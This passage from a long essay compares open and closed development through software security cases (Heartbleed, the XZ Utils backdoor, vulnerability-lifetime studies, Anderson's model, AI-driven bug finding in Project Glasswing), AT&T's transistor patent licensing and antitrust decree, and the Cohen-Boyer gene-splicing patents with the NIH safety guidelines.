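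Microsoft's web server was safe from Heartbleed because it used a different, closed library. Other closed products included OpenSSL, and their customers had to wait for the makers to issue updates. Old bugs also go unnoticed in closed code. In November 2014 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw, found by IBM researchers, that had been in Windows since Windows 95.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Heartbleed was an honest mistake. In 2024 somebody used the openness of a project to put a hole there on purpose.

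XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it more or less alone for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that his health had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon afterwards began issuing the official releases.

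The backdoor came in the February 2024 release. Its main part sat inside files that looked like damaged archives for testing the program, which reviewers had no reason to read. The instructions that unpacked it were in the release packages but not in the public repository where developers look at the code. On some common versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor let whoever held a particular private key run any command without logging in. A rival who discovered the backdoor but lacked the key could have used it only by changing the code, as the intruders did at Juniper.

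Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of something else on a test version of Debian Linux, he saw that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the XZ library, compared the release package with the repository, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

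This is the kind of problem Raymond's longer version describes. Freund, one curious user among many, noticed a delay and could trace it to its cause because the code was open. With a closed product, he would probably have had to report the delay to the manufacturer and wait. Open code also let programmers around the world analyze the backdoor within days.

But openness also made the XZ attack possible, since a stranger with a false name could not have taken over a commercial product by sending in good work for two years. Attackers of closed products have to break in or get hired, and some succeed. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into the network software of SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it before a security firm noticed some nine months later. The XZ backdoor lasted about five weeks, though Freund might not have noticed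 it if it had run a little faster. Two cases can't establish a rate, and nobody knows how many backdoors are still in place in open or closed software.

### How long bugs stay hidden

Famous cases are a poor sample, so several researchers have tried to measure how well the search for flaws works across whole programs.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws makes software much safer. He examined databases of known flaws and could not rule out that people go on finding them in a given piece of software at a constant rate. If they do, the software has so many flaws that fixing some barely reduces the number left, and the effort may do little for safety. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, which they can then use against anyone who has not installed the fix.

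Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed its code through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and recorded when each flaw entered it. About 61% of the lines in the final version predated the study, as did 62% of the reported flaws. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were becoming rarer. But the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began, so the improvement was slow, even though OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

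These results are evidence against Rescorla's most pessimistic reading and support continuing to look for bugs. They provide less evidence about how many people need to look or who should do it.

In his 2011 dissertation, which followed earlier work with Williams, Meneely counted how many developers had changed each file in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, before its release. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% turned out to contain at least one vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest. He found the same pattern in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Meneely linked it to the "too many cooks" problem, in which people change code without coordinating.

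This finding does not refute Linus's law, because the study counted only people who wrote code, and Raymond's claim covers testers and readers too. Files that many people change are often busy and important. The vulnerable kernel files had been changed 14.2 times on average, against 4.0 for the others, and each change could introduce a mistake. The study could also count only the flaws that somebody had found, so a file that got more attention would look worse. Files with nine or more developers made up only 9.5% of the kernel's vulnerable files, which limits how much the number of developers could explain.

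Evidence from Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is more relevant because it concerns people reading code. Chromium's developers review each other's changes before accepting them. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed, even after allowing for file size. Files whose reviewers had experience with earlier security fixes were less likely to contain them. Developers may well assign more reviewers to code that already looks risky, so the first result doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm. The second suggests that who reviews the code matters a good deal.

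Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used the change histories of 11 open source projects to estimate when each known flaw had entered the code and how long it had survived. Flaws lasted four years on average, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, but about two years in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL. Google pays people to attack Chromium and runs automatic tests on it continuously, which may explain part of the gap. OpenSSL is also ten years older, so its flaws have had more time to go unnoticed.

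Other measurements support this, though the times are shorter. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of the flaws it covered went unfixed for more than a year. Qu (2026) analysed 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, most of them not security flaws, and found that they had gone unnoticed for 2.1 years on average. Developers introduced fewer bugs at weekends, but those bugs took longer to find.

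Nobody can make the same measurement on closed code, because its change history is private. So these figures show that publishing code doesn't get its flaws found quickly, but they don't show that closed software does better. They also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true lifetimes are longer.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, used a model to argue in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making bugs easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. He refined the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005).

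Suppose a tester finds bug number $i$ at a rate of $E_i$ per hour. The chance that it is still undiscovered after $t$ hours of testing is then $e^{-E_i t}$. Testers find the easy bugs first. In a large program that contains bugs of every degree of difficulty, the rate at which the remaining ones turn up falls to about

$$\frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. Engineers had known a version of this for years. If they want a large system to run for 100,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least that long.

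Now suppose the owner withholds the source code, and that this makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. The defenders' $t$ hours of testing are now worth only $t/\lambda$ hours. They leave more bugs behind, and someone with the source code would find those at the higher rate of $\lambda K/t$. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either. He is $\lambda$ times slower, so he finds bugs at a rate of

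$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lambda K}{t}=\frac{K}{t},$$

exactly as before. Opening the code reverses both effects, and they cancel again.

Anderson compared this to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-designed type of auction raises the same revenue on average. Real auctions raise very different sums because conditions are never ideal, and the theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to check. His own result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that the defenders fix each one as soon as they find it.

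All of these can fail. IBM, for example, fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also have reason to delay updates, which may break something they rely on. In open source projects, developers often put a security fix into the public code weeks or months before they announce the flaw. Attackers who watch the repository can work out what the fix is for and attack before most users have installed it.

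The search isn't random either. Volunteers mostly fix the bugs that annoy them, and Anderson doubted that they would give the smartcard drivers in Linux as much attention as an enemy government might. He wrote this years before Heartbleed, a bug that was also in a feature few people cared about. Bugs may be related, too. In late 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the devices that protect cash machine PINs, and others soon found so many similar attacks that the devices became largely useless.

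Some departures favour open code. Programmers who know that strangers will read their work may write more carefully, which lowers $K$. Users of open programs may also send better bug reports. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. He took this as a sign that Linux had better code or better testers. The evidence is weak because the two systems differed in many other ways.

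### A million bugs

An older example from Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* looks much worse for defenders. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. A terrorist with a day job can spend 1,000 hours a year looking, while the army's security officer, who has the source code and a large staff, can draw on 10 million hours.

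After a year the defender has found $1-e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%, of the bugs, which is 10,000. The attacker expects to find $1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 1$ bug, and the chance that the defender already knows about it is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his own inputs give the smaller figures.) The defender has worked ten thousand times as many hours and achieved almost nothing, because any one bug the defender misses is enough for the attacker.

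The result is very different if both sides can find bugs 1,000 times faster and the defender searches first. Each bug then takes an average of 1,000,000 hours to find. The chance that a bug escapes 10,000,000 hours of searching is $e^{-10}$, so about 45 of the million remain. The table gives the number of bugs that the attacker can then expect to find in 1,000 hours.

| Average time to find a given bug | What the defender fixes | Bugs left | Bugs the attacker expects to find |
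|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 hours | Everything it finds | About 990,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 hours | Everything it finds | About 45 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 hours | Half of what it finds | About 500,000 | About 500 |
| 1,000,000 hours | Nothing | 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |

If the defender fixes only half of the bugs it finds, faster search makes the attacker 500 times better off than he was at the start. The defender would have to fix about 99.9% of them to return him to his old position. Who gets the faster method first also matters. An attacker who got it before anyone had fixed anything would have about 1,000 working bugs after his 1,000 hours.

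In Anderson's general model, making search easier for both sides makes no difference. The example gives a different result because all of its bugs are equally hard to find, so a defender can find them all. In the general model, there are always harder bugs left to find. Real programs probably lie somewhere in between, and developers keep adding new code with new mistakes, so a defender would never really get down to 45. But the need to fix nearly every bug does not depend much on these details, because attackers can also easily find any bug that defenders could easily find but leave in place.

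### Project Glasswing

Finding bugs became much easier. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve flaws in one set of updates, some dating from the 1990s. AISLE, a firm that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, had found all twelve. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine remotely.

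Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, under the name Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 partners that make or maintain important software, so that they could search for bugs before attackers had a comparable model. As in the worked example, this staged release aims to put defenders first. The head start lasts only as long as the owner controls access, and nobody controls who uses a model with open weights, such as GLM-5.3.

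According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla and Cloudflare own the code they searched and employ people to fix it.

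Anthropic ran a separate search of more than 1,000 open source projects, most of which rely on volunteers. The table covers only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage of the open source search by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by a person | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
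| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

So maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and the reported flaws were a small part of the total. The 530 include some that Anthropic sent unchecked, at the maintainers' request. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* gives a total of 97 fixes, apparently because it counts flaws of every severity.

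Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number. Many of the reports were recent, and its disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It may also have missed fixes that developers made without announcing them. Anthropic concedes, too, that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

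Those two weeks are not slow by earlier standards. GitHub, the largest host of open source projects, reported in 2020 that a flaw could go undetected for up to four years and that developers then typically released a fix within 4.4 weeks, according to ITPro's *GitHub*. But the queue of reports has grown, and a maintainer who can fix one bug in an evening cannot fix forty. Maintainers must also check every report first because so many are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026 after people flooded him with false ones written by AI.

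Commercial users seem to do better. In the first three weeks of a service that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic attributes this to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. It doesn't say how serious those vulnerabilities were, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests closed code now has an advantage at the repair stage, and the worked example shows why that stage matters so much. Money could reduce the gap, and Anthropic has begun to support a Linux Foundation project that helps maintainers deal with reports, much as other companies did after Heartbleed.

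In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who has written about security for decades, questioned the figures. He was glad that the model was finding flaws but thought there was "something fishy about the data". He was puzzled that so few had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The objection is fair, since Anthropic sells the model and chose which statistics to publish. But keeping unfixed flaws secret is normal practice, and some of the evidence comes from other people. Mozilla fixed the Firefox bugs, and the maintainers of wolfSSL, another open encryption library, fixed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge a website's certificate. There is good reason to believe that the model finds many real bugs. The estimate that nearly 3,900 of the open source findings will prove serious is less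 certain, because it assumes that the findings people have checked are typical of the rest.

### Closing the code

At least one company has responded by moving away from open source. In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed the code of its main product and named AI-assisted attacks as the reason. It kept a separate open version for people who want to run the software themselves.

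The protection this gives depends on where the program runs. When a company ships a program to its customers, attackers can take their copy apart, and AI models can help them do it. Anderson cited an estimate that finding bugs in mature software is three to five times harder without the source code, which is a small obstacle if the cost of searching has fallen by a factor of hundreds. Cal.com runs its main product on its own servers, so outsiders can only send it requests and look at the replies, which probably slows them down a good deal more. But the company loses outsiders who would have read the code and reported flaws, and has to do all of the searching itself. It also could not withdraw the versions it had already published, and much of the code on its servers presumably still comes from them.

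## Bell Labs patents and the transistor

Cal.com was free to close its code, but the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had less freedom in the 1950s. The US government was suing it as a monopolist, and AT&T licensed its inventions to anyone partly to avoid being broken up. Economists have since measured what other firms did with the patents, so the case provides unusually good evidence on the market-power claim.

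### The Bell System

AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) did the group's research. People called the group the Bell System.

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for shutting rivals out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

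Bell Labs had by then invented the transistor, which amplifies an electric current or switches it on and off. Vacuum tubes did the same job but were bulky and often burned out. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor in December 1947, and William Shockley conceived a different design, the junction transistor, the following month. According to *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997), Bardeen and Brattain's version had almost no commercial impact in its first ten years, and the industry grew out of Shockley's.

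### The 1952 licences

In 1952 AT&T began to license its transistor patents on standard terms to any company that applied. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) gives the price as $25,000 in advance, about $245,000 in today's money, which AT&T credited against later royalties. AT&T cut the royalty from 5% of a transistor's net selling price in 1950 to 2% in 1953. It charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in homage to Alexander Graham Bell. Stanford University later licensed gene splicing in a similar way.

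In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, all 40 companies paid the fee beforehand, while Nagler and colleagues write that over 30 took a licence afterwards. Historians usually count ten to fourteen foreign companies among the early licensees, most of them European.

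The symposium mattered because a patent rarely explains how to make something well. Anyone could read the main transistor patents by 1951, but making transistors also required producing very pure germanium, growing large single crystals and attaching the wires reliably. At the symposium, Bell Labs taught its licensees these techniques, including a purification method it had kept secret for nearly two years. Engineers nicknamed the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

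AT&T had at least two motives. Its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices during the lawsuit. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, also expected AT&T to benefit from improvements made elsewhere. Bell Labs staff stressed the second motive in memos a decade later, but by then they had reason to prefer that explanation.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited the transistor patents. Inventors have to cite the patents they build on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. They compared 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. After 1952 the transistor patents received about 135% more citations than expected from the comparison. The response per firm was strongest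 among firms that had sent people to the symposia, although about two-thirds of the increase came from firms that had not. Citations did not rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956, so permission and teaching seem to have mattered more than the price.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since nothing else invented in those years was much like the transistor. Three of the same economists and a colleague had earlier estimated it at 52%, using a broader set of patents. Nagler and colleagues also concede that some of the inventions might have come anyway, but later.

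Morton was right that outsiders would find things Bell Labs had missed. Jack Kilby attended the 1952 symposium for Centralab, a small company. Six years later, at Texas Instruments, he built one of the first integrated circuits, which put several components on a single piece of semiconductor. This is the closest the transistor's history comes to supporting the error-detection claim, though Kilby found an opportunity rather than a flaw.

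### The 1956 settlement

The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, helped AT&T in the lawsuit. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts the events from congressional hearings. With the department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. The Secretary of Defense wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

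The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding without a trial. AT&T had to license, free of charge, every patent issued before that date to anyone who applied, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which had exchanged patent licences with AT&T since 1932. For later patents, AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty but could not refuse an applicant. It had to stay out of every business except telecommunications but could keep Western Electric.

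A compulsory licence of this kind removes a company's right to refuse to license its patents, without breaking the company up. Competitors no longer need to bargain with it or risk a lawsuit, and courts don't have to supervise its daily business. But the remedy works only if the patents were keeping competitors out. A company can also prepare for the remedy. From early 1955 AT&T slowed its pending applications at the patent office, apparently so that the patents would be issued after the cut-off date and could still earn royalties.

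### What other firms did with the patents

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Watzinger and colleagues focused on the 4,731 that AT&T had obtained before the lawsuit, because the suit might have influenced what the company patented later. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 comparison patents by publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949.

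Between 1949 and 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally often. Then the Bell patents pulled ahead. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that without the settlement each would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The actual figure was higher by 0.020, and

$$\frac{0.020}{0.115}\approx 17\%.$$

If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it adds up to about 940 extra citations over six years. The table shows where the increase came from.

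| Citations to the Bell patents, 1955–1960 | Change because of the settlement |
|---|---|
| From all other companies and inventors | 17% more |
| From young and small firms and individual inventors | 32% more |
| From older or larger firms | 6% more, too little to distinguish from zero |
| From General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access | No increase |
| From patents for telephone equipment | Almost no increase |

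"Young and small" means that a firm or inventor had first applied for a patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. These firms and inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations, but only a third of all citations. Before the settlement, AT&T had preferred to swap licences with companies that had patents of their own to offer, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Citations did not increase among the four companies that already had access, which makes it less likely that the increase came from Bell's fields becoming more popular.

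An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7%, not 17%. It gave 17% as the rise in the number of patents in the affected fields, which the 2017 paper puts at about 25%. Nagler and colleagues later repeated the citation analysis without the transistor patents, and their figures again work out at roughly 17%. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. This seems to be the finding to rely on, with the 17% as a rough guide.

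The 25% increase is harder to credit to the settlement alone, because patenting in those fields began to climb in 1953, three years before the decree and soon after the transistor licences. Watzinger and colleagues also valued the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that nobody would have made any of those inventions without free access to the Bell patents.

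Under compulsory licensing, AT&T built on its own patents a little less often, but the gain among other companies was larger. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, although Schumpeter's argument suggests that licensing might have discouraged AT&T from doing research. It moved its research towards telephones, the only business AT&T was allowed to keep. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. A company without that protection might have reacted differently.

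### Why telephone equipment was different

The settlement achieved least in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. About 42% of the patents were in that industry. Competitors could now use them for free to make better telephones, but they still had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T's telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market.

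In May 1954 Stanley Barnes, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called licensing at reasonable royalties "only good window dressing", because competitors could not catch up with Western Electric. He later defended the decree, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough. In 1959 a congressional committee called the decree "devoid of merit".

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether telephone technology had less left to invent, and found no sign that AT&T's own telephone patenting was declining. Their explanation also depends on the assumption that free patents would otherwise help every industry about equally, which they cannot prove. But later history supports their explanation. The government sued AT&T again in 1974 over much the same conduct, and under a 1982 settlement AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

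Open licensing therefore limited AT&T's power where patents were the main obstacle and newcomers could reach customers without going through AT&T. In telephones, AT&T was itself the customer, and only a break-up changed that. Anyone who wants to tie antitrust relief to the open release of AI models would also have to ask who controls access to the customers.

The ban on other businesses probably helped too. A small electronics firm that built on a Bell patent knew that AT&T could not enter its market and undercut it, so the free licences may not account for all of the 17%. The ban also shaped Unix, the operating system that Bell Labs developed from 1969 and that Stallman's GNU imitated. AT&T could not go into the software business, so it licensed the source code to universities cheaply. After the break-up freed it from the ban, it sold Unix commercially at much higher prices.

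### What the military wanted kept secret

Secrecy orders during the Second World War had delayed the publication of 27 of the 110 patents that Nagler and colleagues trace to Bell Labs' transistor researchers and date to 1952 or earlier. Bell Labs first kept the transistor itself secret for commercial reasons, saying nothing for six months while it prepared its patent applications. Bray (1997), a physicist who had worked on germanium at Purdue University, recalls that Bardeen and Brattain were afraid Purdue would publish first.

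On 23 June 1948, a week before the public announcement, Ralph Bown of Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor to a group of military officers. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999) misdates the meeting to 1949 but gives the fullest account. Bown told the officers that the press would see the same demonstration. He did not ask for permission because he and Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs, did not want to make it easy for the services to classify the device. Some officers wanted to keep it secret at least until they understood what it could do, but none of the services objected before the announcement.

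According to a popular account on the website History of Computer Communications, Bell Labs gave the military only a week's notice to prevent it from blocking the release. The short notice is well documented, but Brattain recalled in 1974 that the officers "had to take action if they wanted to stop it", which means that they could have stopped it.

The harder dispute came later, over manufacturing. The services wanted to keep production methods from the Soviet Union, but they also wanted several American companies to supply them with transistors. At a symposium for military users and their contractors in September 1951, Bell Labs explained what transistors could do but not how to make them, which licensees learned the following April. In effect, the basic science was public, manufacturing know-how went to companies that signed a licence, and the services could still classify any weapon that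 used the device.

Keeping the transistor itself secret would not have worked for long. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, built a similar device in 1948 without knowing of the American one. Soviet researchers used published accounts to make a laboratory copy by 1949. The announcement therefore probably added little risk. Soviet factories remained well behind American ones, which suggests that the know-how was harder to copy than the physics.

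Sony, then a small Tokyo company with a different name, became the best-known foreign licensee. The Computer History Museum lists it among the participants in the April 1952 symposium, but this is almost certainly wrong, since Nagler and colleagues date Sony's application to 1953 and its licence to 1954. The Sony engineer Kazuo Iwama then toured Western Electric's factories and sent home detailed reports. Sony's pocket radio of 1957 sold more than 1.5 million units, and by the end of the decade Japanese companies were selling millions of transistor radios a year in the United States. As a result, American radio manufacturers lost much of their market, a commercial loss that the officers at Bown's demonstration had not been worried about.

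## Gene splicing patents and the human genome

Unlike AT&T, Stanford University faced no antitrust lawsuit when it offered gene splicing to every company that applied. It also hoped to use the licence to make companies follow safety rules, which AT&T had not tried. In later cases a single company controlled genetic data or a genetic test, so biology also allows a comparison between open licensing and exclusive control.

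### What Stanford licensed

Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), met at a conference in Hawaii in 1972, according to Bera's *The story of the Cohen-Boyer patents*. Cohen worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own chromosome. Boyer's laboratory had an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1973 they used the enzyme to open a plasmid, inserted a foreign gene into the gap and put the ring into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides. With the right control signals in the DNA, it also makes the protein the gene encodes, so a tank of bacteria can produce human insulin.

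Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, heard about the work from a newspaper article in May 1974. Cohen at first wanted no patents. In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, an interview with the historian Sally Smith Hughes, Reimers (1998) recalled arguing to him that drug companies would not spend heavily on development without some protection from competitors, and that a licence could require them to follow safety guidelines.

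Stanford applied a week before the American filing deadline, which falls one year after an inventor publishes. Many other countries did not allow filing after publication, so the two universities had patent rights only in the United States. The first patent, issued in December 1980, covered the method. Two more, issued in 1984 and 1988, covered the engineered plasmids and cells. All three expired in December 1997.

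Reimers usually gave one company an exclusive licence, because most university inventions need a firm willing to pay for development. He thought gene splicing was different, since every company in the field would need it. When Genentech, which Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976, asked for exclusive rights to make any protein with the method, Reimers refused. Universities' standard patent agreement with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for much of the research, also required them to try non-exclusive licences first. They could grant a temporary exclusive licence if a company needed one as an incentive.

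Reimers also kept the price low because he was unsure the patents would survive in court. Licensing officers at several companies told him they would have refused to pay more. He hired well-known litigators anyway and let companies know.

A licensee paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year in advance royalties. The royalty on a finished product fell from 1% to 0.5% as its sales grew, so a drug that sold $100 million a year cost its maker a little over $500,000. Companies that sold the engineered cells themselves paid 10%, because Reimers feared that somebody might otherwise sell the cells cheaply to a manufacturer whose end product the patents did not cover. *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents* (Kramer, 1981) reported that Genentech, Eli Lilly and five other large companies had commented on drafts of the agreement. Stanford offered better terms to companies that signed by 15 December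 1981, and 73 did.

Maryann Feldman, Alessandra Colaianni and Kang Liu published the standard study of the Cohen/Boyer licensing programme in 2007. They counted 468 licensees, an estimated 2,442 products with more than $35 billion in sales, and $255 million in income for the two universities. Licensees therefore paid about 0.7% of their sales. GW Law's *Bertram Rowland and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patent* lists insulin, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, and erythropoietin for dialysis patients among the main products.

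Most of these drugs took years to reach the market. The National Academies put the total income at $139 million by February 1995, so nearly half of the eventual total came in later, mostly in the last three years before the patents expired. American patents at the time ran for seventeen years from issue, so six years of argument with the patent office had pushed their expiry into the years of high sales.

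Stanford also opened its patent application to the public while the examiner was still reviewing it, which almost nobody did. Albert Halluin, a patent lawyer then at Exxon, wrote a paper listing reasons why the patent would be worthless. Stanford gave the paper to the examiner and answered it during the examination. Some company lawyers were annoyed with Halluin because they wanted to save his arguments for a trial. Here outside criticism made the owner's monopoly harder to attack, an unusual result for the error-detection claim. Stanford later closed the file, partly because newspapers reported every rejection and Cohen disliked the attention.

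### A tax on a method already in use

Feldman and colleagues call the programme the gold standard for university licensing and say that young firms used a licence to look respectable to investors. Other writers think the programme achieved little except income. *Universities* (2018), on the pro-patent site IPWatchdog, quotes the objection that such a method would have spread without patents and that licences only made commercial development more expensive. The article disputes this, citing the growth of the industry.

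Reimers mostly agreed with the critics. He told Hughes that a non-exclusive licensing programme "is really a tax" and that the industry would have grown without it. Firms had already used the method for years without paying. Bell Labs had taught its licensees how to make transistors, but any competent molecular biologist could already learn gene splicing from journals and colleagues.

Stanford's licensing fee does not seem to have done much harm. About 80 new American biotechnology firms appeared in 1981, the year Stanford started to charge, according to the National Library of Medicine. European and Japanese firms could use the method at home for free, yet their industries grew more slowly than the American one. The countries also differed in many other ways, such as the supply of venture capital, but the fee can't have been a large obstacle.

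The assessment of the programme also depends on which alternative it is compared with. If Stanford had published the method without patenting it, everyone would have had the same access for free, although the universities would have had less money for research. If it had accepted Genentech's offer, one company would have had a claim on nearly all protein drugs made by gene splicing in the United States. Stanford's choice was much closer to free publication than to accepting the offer.

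Non-exclusive licensing does not stop a patent holder from trying to prolong its royalties. *Columbia University's Axel Patents* (Colaianni and Cook-Deegan, 2009) describes how Columbia patented a method for putting foreign genes into cells that have a nucleus, licensed it to many companies and earned about $790 million. The original patents expired in 2000, but in 2002 Columbia obtained a new one that could have extended the royalties until 2019. Licensees sued, and Columbia promised not to enforce the new patent against them.

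### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

While Stanford was applying for its patent, biologists were arguing about whether gene splicing was safe. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching there, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. An outsider was able to raise the concern because Mertz had talked openly about the work before it was done.

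In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait.

The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment as too hazardous and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier work, they also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Reimers recalled that one such strain was too weak to be of much use in experiments.

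As researchers found that ordinary laboratory strains were less dangerous than they had feared, the NIH began relaxing its rules on gene splicing in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No one has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments. That record does not settle later questions, such as whether to publish research that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily.

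The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, so a drug company working with its own funds could ignore them.

### A licence as a safety rule

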